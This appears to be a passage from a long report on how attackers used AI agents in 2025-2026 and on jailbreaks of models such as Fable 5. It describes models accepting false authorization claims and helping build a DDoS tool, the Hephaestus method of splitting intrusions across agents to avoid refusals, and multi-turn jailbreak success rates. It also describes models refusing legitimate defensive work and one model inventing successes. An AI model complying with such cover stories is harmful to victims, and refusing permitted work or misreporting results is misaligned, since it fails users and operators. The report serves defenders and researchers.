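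He then claimed that the recipients were former members of his own website. The model accepted this without evidence and reversed its whole assessment, concluding that the subject lines were accurate and that no ethical question remained. It also supplied an excuse the operator hadn't thought of, suggesting that the other companies' names on the files were probably just labels his team had given them. But elsewhere in the sessions, he had described those same files as separate outside audiences.

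Cisco Talos checked the claim against public sources. Posts from 2009 to 2011 describe the website as a social network that took over new members' address books and sent invitations to people who had never joined. The model could not verify the membership list, but it had the file names and explained them away. Knowing more about the user's identity would not have corrected that mistake.

### A refusal after the tool existed

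In another case, the model grew more suspicious and did not change its mind, but it had already done the important part of the work. The user wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many devices until it stops working. He first said he was testing the protection on his home network. The model asked about the target, accepted his answers and built the tool.

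After that, the user's requests fitted the story less and less. He complained that devices weren't connecting properly, mentioned Android televisions and wanted the login check removed. The model began to refuse, apparently because so many devices were connecting, and kept refusing when he insisted that they were his own virtual machines. By then he seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

Cisco Talos credits the model for resisting but notes that the basic tool was finished. The refusals did have some effect, because the user understood little of the code and had to argue with the model again over each fault. The researchers say any future attacks would depend on whether he could get the model to cooperate. An experienced programmer could have repaired the finished tool without help.

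A model can only base a refusal on what it has received so far. The first request was for something a real tester might want, and the evidence against the user appeared later, partly because the tool was working. Refusing the first request would have prevented the harm, but it would also have meant refusing every honest person who asked for the same thing. A later ban could not remove the code he had already saved.

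Models also pushed back from the start in some of the recovered sessions. This often happened when inexperienced users asked for a broad search for flaws in a company's systems. One model asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement on what it could test. Another was willing to confirm flaws by reading data but wouldn't change anything on a live system. Such users sometimes got more help just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

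### Hephaestus

The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit arranged their work so that the question of permission seldom came up. Hephaestus is a set of agents and written procedures that can carry out an intrusion, from the first research on a victim to lasting access, without a person operating it. Oasis Security analysed the toolkit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*.

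The toolkit divides an operation among more than a dozen agents with different roles, and into 15 numbered procedures that each cover one stage. No agent receives the full objective. The operators wrote the instructions in neutral language, so a request doesn't sound like part of an attack. Cisco Talos found a series of successful break-ins over several months, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of model objections or guardrail interventions.

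GTG-1002 had also split its work among many agents, but its operators gave Claude a cover story about who they were. Hephaestus relies less on a cover story. Even a model much better at spotting false authorizations would still receive a series of small technical jobs with nothing obviously wrong in them.

Hephaestus is a red-team toolkit, software that tests an organisation by imitating an attacker, and legitimate testers use the same class of tools. Cisco Talos found it difficult in such cases to tell whether the operators had a client or had made one up to convince the model. Researchers with the complete files can't always tell, so an agent that receives only one fragment is very unlikely to be able to.

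### Whose logs researchers find

The logs are good evidence about particular attackers, but they can't be used to measure how often guardrails fail, because they come only from people who made a mistake. The attacker in the OALABS case ran his agents on somebody else's server, and the one in the Mexican case left conversations where others could find them. Nick Biasini of Cisco told Axios that his team's files also came from attackers who had exposed them by accident. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, found another collection of agent sessions among well over a hundred thousand files in an attacker's exposed working folder.

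Failed attempts leave much less evidence. An attacker whose first requests are all refused may give up and never build a server full of tools and stolen data, and one who loses an account on the first day leaves only one day of logs. OALABS's friend looked for an intruder because an intrusion had already happened. The recovered logs therefore make guardrails look weaker than they are in general.

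More careful attackers are also missing, which may bias the results in the opposite direction. People who protect their servers may also be better at avoiding refusals, as the Hephaestus operators were. But attackers who are careless with their servers can still be skilled with agents. The Cisco Talos collection includes some advanced users, who built far more capable systems than the novices did. Nobody has enough information to say which of these biases is larger.

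The collection can't provide a rate either. Cisco Talos reports that "most" attackers got models to comply, but doesn't give the number of attackers, sessions or refusals. Its examples are meant to illustrate a range of behaviour, and some of the people in them were probably honest. One researcher had a file listing which systems a private bug bounty allowed him to test and which it didn't. The model cooperated with him throughout and helped document more than 40 findings, but it would be a mistake to count his sessions as guardrail failures.

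Some of the files are incomplete. For the French-speaking operator, the researchers recovered the standing instructions and the results but no conversation, so nobody can tell whether the model ever refused. A Turkish-speaking operator had hijacked file-sharing programs to mine cryptocurrency and used AI widely on his servers, but nothing in the surviving sessions connects the AI to the mining tools.

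Even a complete log shows only what the user saw, including refusals. It leaves out any silent warning to the AI company's staff or decision to watch the account, and a ban may appear only as the point where the sessions end. The companies have records of these actions and of the attempts that failed. They could publish how many accounts sought help with intrusions, how many got it, and how much those accounts had done before they were banned.

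Whether an attacker leaves logs depends less on the kind of model than flyingpenguin suggests. The harness saved a thousand session logs on the machine of an attacker who used a paid service, and it can do the same for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The commentary argues that an attacker with a local model would leave nothing, but what would be missing is the AI company's copy. Switching models doesn't necessarily remove the record either. Cisco Talos recovered the files of a Spanish-speaking attacker who had moved to an "uncensored" model after another refused, though it doesn't specify where that model ran.

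### Whether stricter refusals would help

Sergei, the reverse engineer who wrote the editor's note in the OALABS report, opposes stricter guardrails that would wrongly block more requests from security testers. Models have often blocked his own legitimate requests. He argues that an attacker could probably do the same work with a less restrictive model such as Kimi, so stricter guardrails would mostly hinder testers. He also doubts that people can reliably tell an authorized test from a crime, let alone language models. The report cites the leaked handbook of the Conti ransomware gang and remarks that a test and a ransomware attack often differ only in who pays for the report.

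Other evidence suggests that strict refusals also hinder defenders. *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol authorization refusals* (S. B. Writer, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests that contained security terms 2.72 times as often as similar requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure. *When the defenders got locked out* (Onyx Digital) reports that after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team asked leading commercial models to help reconstruct the attack, and models including Claude Opus and Fable refused.

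In the competition study, models refused more often when users said they had authorization, whereas in the attackers' logs the same kind of claim worked well. Both findings can be true. Mentioning permission may lead a model to associate the request with crime, as perhaps happened in the Nx attack, but an attacker with plenty of time can reword the claim until it succeeds. The logs also over-represent the people for whom it succeeded. If this explanation is right, the present guardrails most hinder honest users who explain their situation once and accept the answer.

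The argument against stricter refusals is strongest for the early stages of an intrusion, when testers and attackers need the same things. It is weaker for later stages because a tester may want to estimate what a breach would cost the client, but doesn't need a list of ways to sell the client's data. Most of the violations in the OALABS logs concerned selling stolen data, and the attacker still got his list. Firmer refusals at that stage would hinder testers very little. They would also achieve less than early refusals because the data has already been stolen, although an inexperienced thief might struggle to profit from it without help.

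Refusals can still hinder attackers when other models are available, because some attackers evidently don't know of an alternative or would rather not use one. The man with the televisions kept arguing with a model that had started refusing his requests, and the Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time on the first model before he switched.

Cisco Talos is more critical of the guardrails than OALABS is. It concludes that they are not working as expected, but sees their main difficulty as supporting legitimate testing and research without helping criminals. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, and that the models were "in a tough spot" because people do this kind of work for a living. He advises organisations that attackers target to keep records of what AI agents do on their networks, set up decoys to catch hostile agents, and not rely on somebody else's model to refuse.

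## What attackers did with compromised agents, March 2025 to August 2026

An attacker can have a compromised agent prepare an attack, for example by writing malicious software. The attacker can also let the agent work inside a victim's network and choose its own next steps. The broadest public evidence on how attackers use agents comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

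### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It banned others in the same period, but the researchers chose these 832 because they knew enough about each to compare its activity with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They summarized what each account had done and matched the actions to entries in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. ATT&CK groups its techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and the accounts had used Claude for all 14.

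| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

The uses overlap, since the median account used 16 techniques. Four in five accounts misused Claude Code, so most of these attackers had an agent that could run commands, but they used it mainly to build tools and make those tools harder to detect. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one compromised computer to others in the same network.

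The study appears to count a technique whether Claude carried it out or only helped write code for it. That may partly explain why more than half the accounts collected data while so few moved through a network. Someone can have Claude write a program that steals files, then run the program without Claude.

### A score that adds its parts

The researchers also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings of how threatening the attacker seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible consequences are.

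Security specialists often multiply such factors instead, so that a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Multiplying makes sense for judging whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail, but it would hide cases that an AI developer wants to notice. Guru and colleagues give the example of a novice who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The novice has no malicious intent, so the multiplied score would be zero even though the exploit is dangerous. A criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim would also score zero.

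An additive score shows both cases, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will work, and an account can score well above zero without having harmed anyone.

The mean score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score. The scoring method may explain some of this, because the score counts the model's contribution, and a model that works inside a victim's network contributes a lot. The researchers checked whether the attackers' technical skill was driving the results. When they removed skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking hardly changed. Skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), so the more skilled attackers did not reliably get the most from Claude.

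Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also found signs that what attackers wanted had changed. Searches for user accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9% more common, and automated copying of data out of a network became 6.2% more common. Attackers usually do both after they have broken in. The development of attack capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

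These changes are small compared with the jump in the scores, and the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. The researchers also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but the shares can't establish that because they describe a selected group of accounts. The researchers count each account as one attacker, although GTG-1002 alone used many accounts.

### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002 could get the maximum score with an unremarkable 30 techniques because a list of techniques records what happened in an attack but not who decided what to do next. Suppose two attackers each scan a network, log in to a server and copy a database. ATT&CK would list the same techniques for both, even if one asks Claude for a script at each step, runs it and thinks about the result, while the other has an agent that runs the commands, reads the results and picks the next target itself.

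GTG-1002 worked in the second way. The study doesn't break down the score, but the model's contribution and the consequences must both have rated very highly.

ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack or changes direction without asking anyone. Anthropic has been talking with MITRE about adding such entries. Anthropic expects the harness to become a better sign of danger than the techniques, because more attackers will ask models for the same things.

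### A Russian spy with automated workflows

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes in detail attackers who built or downloaded such harnesses. One actor, GTG-20006, spied on government and military targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic found the activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, as Martin explains.

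The attacker targeted more than 20 organisations. Agents researched and registered internet addresses for phishing, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. They also organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' written instructions for this work.

Agents also maintained GTG-20006's malware. Once a security company can recognise a malicious program, its products can block it, and the attacker normally has to spend time on a replacement. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products detected its programs, then change and rebuild any that were detected until they no longer were. Anthropic argues that this reverses the usual burden, "at least in theory", because an attacker could get around a new detection faster than defenders could produce the next one. It doesn't report how long the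 rebuilding took or how often it worked.

The actor took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed details of an unannounced product.

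To reach some individuals, the actor broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used them to deliver malware to guests. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026, which gives this part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

### Extortionists who named a goal and waited

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several sets of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data theft and extortion group. They wanted customer data that a company would pay to keep private, and had little preference about which company they took it from.

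This kind of crime starts with a search for any poorly secured system, and one French-speaking operator automated that search. The operator's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. This search and a similar one of GitHub supplied the logins for most of the operator's confirmed break-ins.

Once inside a company's systems, the affiliates often gave the agent a general goal, such as retrieving data with a stolen login, and left it to examine the systems, write the programs it needed and keep trying. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking". Many of the operators may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Every company arranges its databases and permissions differently, and an intruder used to need time and expertise to learn a new arrangement, but an agent can work it out by reading the documentation.

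Several of the intrusions were fast. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

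The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to pressure the victim. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Other details come from the criminals' own claims. They said they could remotely control the electric car chargers that an energy company had installed in people's homes. One claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he or she had robbed and extorted.

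### One person and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, along with the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the actor broke into at least 14. That success rate appears higher than GTG-1002's, but the two chose very different victims and Anthropic may not have counted successes in the same way.

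The hacktivist ran the campaign on stolen AI keys and used a harness in which one agent managed others that explored the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. In one session, the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is consistent with the WordPress exploit if the flaw was new but the type of attack was familiar. The hacktivist also used other ways to get in.

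The actor copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox with 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. About 140,000 records came from a platform for managing political campaigns and included people's political opinions.

The actor's use of this data was perhaps worse than the break-ins. With Claude's help, the actor built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, then published it on the dark web. Anyone who found it could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. One person built the whole program, including the code to import many kinds of data, match records belonging to the same person and rank the results. For this actor, the agent's ordinary programming skill mattered at least as much as its hacking skill.

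### Agents that kept working overnight

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, used agents to look for new security flaws around the clock. Their agents took apart the software of security products and network equipment, suggested where it might be vulnerable, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) in a month. The operators confirmed several flaws in one major security product in their own lab.

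Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the pair as running the project, but Anthropic identifies them only as members of a larger team. The group targeted about fifty organisations, and its successful attacks included stealing student data from an education company. It also used thirteen agents to collect publicly available material, including US military documents, on a schedule.

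### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google reported in September 2026 that an attacker, probably after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud systems during the second quarter of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker then built several agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks, and used them to scan for vulnerable systems and collect logins, compromising thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours.

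The agents dealt with errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. They ran inside the first victim's cloud account, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses and was harder to recognise as an attack. A company whose account was used this way could therefore appear to be attacking thousands of strangers.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* counts the original cloud break-in as part of the six hours, along with planning, building and running the campaign. CyberInsider applies the figure only to building and launching the credential theft. Either way, a defender who reviews alerts once a day could have missed the whole operation. Google's researchers considered the case significant because the agents combined familiar hacking techniques so quickly and with so little help, though they found no new ones.

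CyberInsider also describes a server where Google found a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Google reported this as a separate discovery, so the figure isn't a count of what the six-hour campaign stole.

### What people still decided

Human involvement varied widely among the September cases. Some attackers used Claude only as an assistant for writing malware or phishing pages. GTG-20006 had Claude run commands in victims' networks, while a person made each decision about whom to target. At the other extreme, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist left groups of agents to attack several victims at once for hours or days.

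The degree of human involvement also varied within a single operation. The Russian actor chose targets personally but used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage automatically. Most of these campaigns therefore don't fit well under a single label such as "autonomous" or "human-directed".

People generally decided whom to attack, whether the results were any good, and how to profit from them. GTG-1002's operators had also made the first two decisions themselves in 2025. These decisions take little time compared with the work an agent can do between them, so leaving them to a person doesn't slow an attack much. They are also where a mistake by the agent would do the attacker the most harm. Demanding a ransom for worthless data, for example, could spoil the extortion, which is much worse than wasting an hour on a useless server.

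How bad an intrusion is depends on what the victim holds and what the attacker does with it, not on how autonomous the attack is. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents ran without anyone having to start them each time, but they gathered publicly available documents. GTG-20006 chose every target by hand and stole military technology. Anthropic reports that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises.

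Autonomy mainly increases the number of attacks. Anthropic reasons that agents cut the labour and skill each attack requires, while a successful attack pays about as much as before. Small organisations that were once not worth an expert's time can then become worthwhile targets, even if most attempts fail.

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. On 16 November, it reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaw each update fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

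No person took part in any stage of the intrusion, but somebody had to build the system and supply it with keys to AI services. A file in the system contained instructions for the user on where to put the keys. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, adds that Google's analysts rated the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out multiple stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the operator set the system up and then left it alone. Neither account explains whether a person chose the French sites.

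Automated attacks of this kind also have weaknesses. According to Otto, the tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of evidence. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a pair of security updates in October, but most, probably written by AI, didn't work.

### What the developers can't see

A developer sees little beyond what attackers ask of its own models. Anthropic can't follow an attacker who moves to another company's model after a ban, and it sees a victim's network mostly through the results the agent receives and the summaries the agent writes. Claude sometimes invented successes when it worked for GTG-1002. The September case studies seldom specify which losses a victim has confirmed, so some of the smaller details may be wrong.

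Google's six-hour case came from investigators at Mandiant, its incident response business. They work from the victim's side, which gives better evidence of the harm an attack did. But neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider names the chatbot or explains how the attacker got it to cooperate.

The choice of cases is another limit. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable it has found, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but the researchers needed detailed information about each one, which probably favours heavy users of Claude over attackers who asked for one script and left. Both sources also include only people Anthropic caught. As its detection improves, the record will show more misuse even if attackers do nothing differently.

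None of these sources measures how much worse AI made the attacks. Anthropic tries to judge this from the attacks' speed, scale and depth, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without agents. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it used agents. The hacktivist is the most persuasive example of AI making a difference, since it is hard to imagine one person attacking 42 organisations and building that search engine in a single spring without a lot of help.

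The largest gap in Anthropic's report is that it says little about how the Russian spy, the extortionists and the hacktivist got past the guardrails. Stolen keys can explain how an attacker avoided a ban, but not how the attacker got the model to help. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which of these campaigns firmer refusals would have stopped. All the cyber operations in the report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards.

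## A reported bypass takes two models offline, and developers add safeguards, June to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strictest safeguards yet. Three days later, after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, the US government restricted the model and Anthropic switched it off worldwide.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 is the version for everyone else. When its classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, they block it or, as SC Media explains, pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

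### Three days in June

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that people could jailbreak the new models, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give them information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran these tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

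The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m., was told it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

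The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from both models under export controls, the rules on what technology a company may supply to foreigners. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the ban included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

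According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order did not cover Anthropic's less capable models, so attackers could still use the ones they had been misusing. The shutdown mostly affected legitimate users. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

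### A serious failure or a narrow one

Officials believed that the bypass gave access to the abilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for a broad release, and if the safeguards on Fable 5 failed completely, the public would have much the same model.

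The government could also use this to answer the objection that rival models had similar weaknesses. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was more capable than Mythos, so the others did not pose the same risk. On this view, the risk from a jailbreak depends on how much of a model's ability it could unlock, and a demonstration may show only a small part of that.

The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior White House official described the controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate, IAPP reports. Another official complained that Anthropic had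 known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but that applies to other developers' models too.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow, unlocking one specific behaviour and leaving the other safeguards working. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique was used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

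A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said the first call gave it no details it could act on. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

After more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more of its evidence. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

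These tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what the same technique could have obtained from a harder target. Anthropic was right to call the technique minor if it worked only on easy vulnerabilities, but officials had reason to worry if the researchers stopped after a few easy ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Outsiders can't check this because Amazon's report isn't public and, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* noted, the government had not disclosed the order either.

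Anthropic's side is still better documented. The company named the models it tested and described the results, while the claim about "full cyber abilities" comes from press reports and has no public example. Both sides also had other interests. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The administration had been arguing with the company for months over the military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

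Outside critics mostly attacked the government's decision. The R Street Institute, a think tank, asked why GPT-5.5 faced no similar controls if the same technique worked on it. The government's point that Mythos is more capable is a partial answer. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, instead blamed Anthropic's marketing. He argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

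### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations whose identity it could check. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, but some of Project Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

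Anthropic had meanwhile worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the change may do very little to stop someone who wanted only those. It is mainly useful as a precaution, in case the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. The 99% figure covers one known technique, not attacks in general.

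Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion accurately, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old safeguards had failed badly.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers who don't work on security.

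Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that go beyond existing capabilities in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show the government its threat reports before publishing them. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research. It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all the leading developers. These commitments are voluntary, though Anthropic wants binding rules eventually.

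### A scale for rating jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for merely informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

The rating adds up scores for four properties of a jailbreak:

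- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always rated CJS-0. For any other jailbreak, the total sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can rate it higher, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but not lower.

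Anthropic illustrates the first property with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so the attacker would gain nothing.

Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, which put the capability gain at zero, and far higher by the government's. Using the scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique could get Fable 5 to do anything that other models couldn't, which both sides could test.

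One weakness of the framework is that capability gain depends on what else is available. GTG-1002 saved a great deal of labour by getting Claude to do ordinary hacking work. If several other models could have done that work equally well, a jailbreak like GTG-1002's might score low even though it contributed to real break-ins. The developer of a jailbroken model also has an interest in a low rating, so it matters who assigns it. The framework is an early draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism of it.

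Anthropic also set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. It promises to start on temporary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how serious they are.

### Blocking single requests

Trained refusals and classifiers interrupt misuse at its first stage, when an attacker tries to get an agent to cooperate. They can also stop an intrusion partway through. Their great advantage is that they can block a request before it does any harm. But they rely on limited evidence, and most people who make dual-use requests are honest.

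To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose users send 10,000 dual-use requests, 100 of them malicious. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 495 |
| Allowed | 10 | 9,405 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Only about 15% of the requests the classifier blocks come from attackers, even though it looks accurate. Honest users so outnumber attackers that blocking a small share of legitimate requests by mistake produces more blocks than catching a large share of malicious ones.

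A stricter setting would block more legitimate requests for each malicious one it stopped. If the classifier caught 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly flagged 15% of the others, it would stop nine more malicious requests and 990 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those nine requests could do. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided that the abilities the classifier guards justified a much larger safety margin than in any earlier release, even though it knew this would frustrate users.

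Because blocked requests are sent to Opus 4.8, a programmer whose harmless request sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. A security tester may not get one, because Opus 4.8 also refuses some requests.

The example also treats every request as a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure.

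### What happens when the attacker keeps talking

Cisco measured the effect of persistence in May 2026, shortly before the release of Fable 5. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts designed to get past its safeguards. They also ran 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's answers by rewording a refused request, playing a role or asking for a little more each time.

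The success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for the longer conversations. Three models show how much the results could change:

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe when tested with single prompts, but attacks spread over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Opus 4.5. In an earlier study of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-prompt attacks.

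But longer conversations didn't always help attackers. All three Amazon Nova models resisted them better than single prompts, and the attack success rate for Nova Lite was almost 35 percentage points lower. The two tests used different kinds of attack, so part of each gap may come from the kind of attack rather than the number of turns.

Turning on reasoning mode also lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. Users of products built on the model may be unable to tell whether that mode is on.

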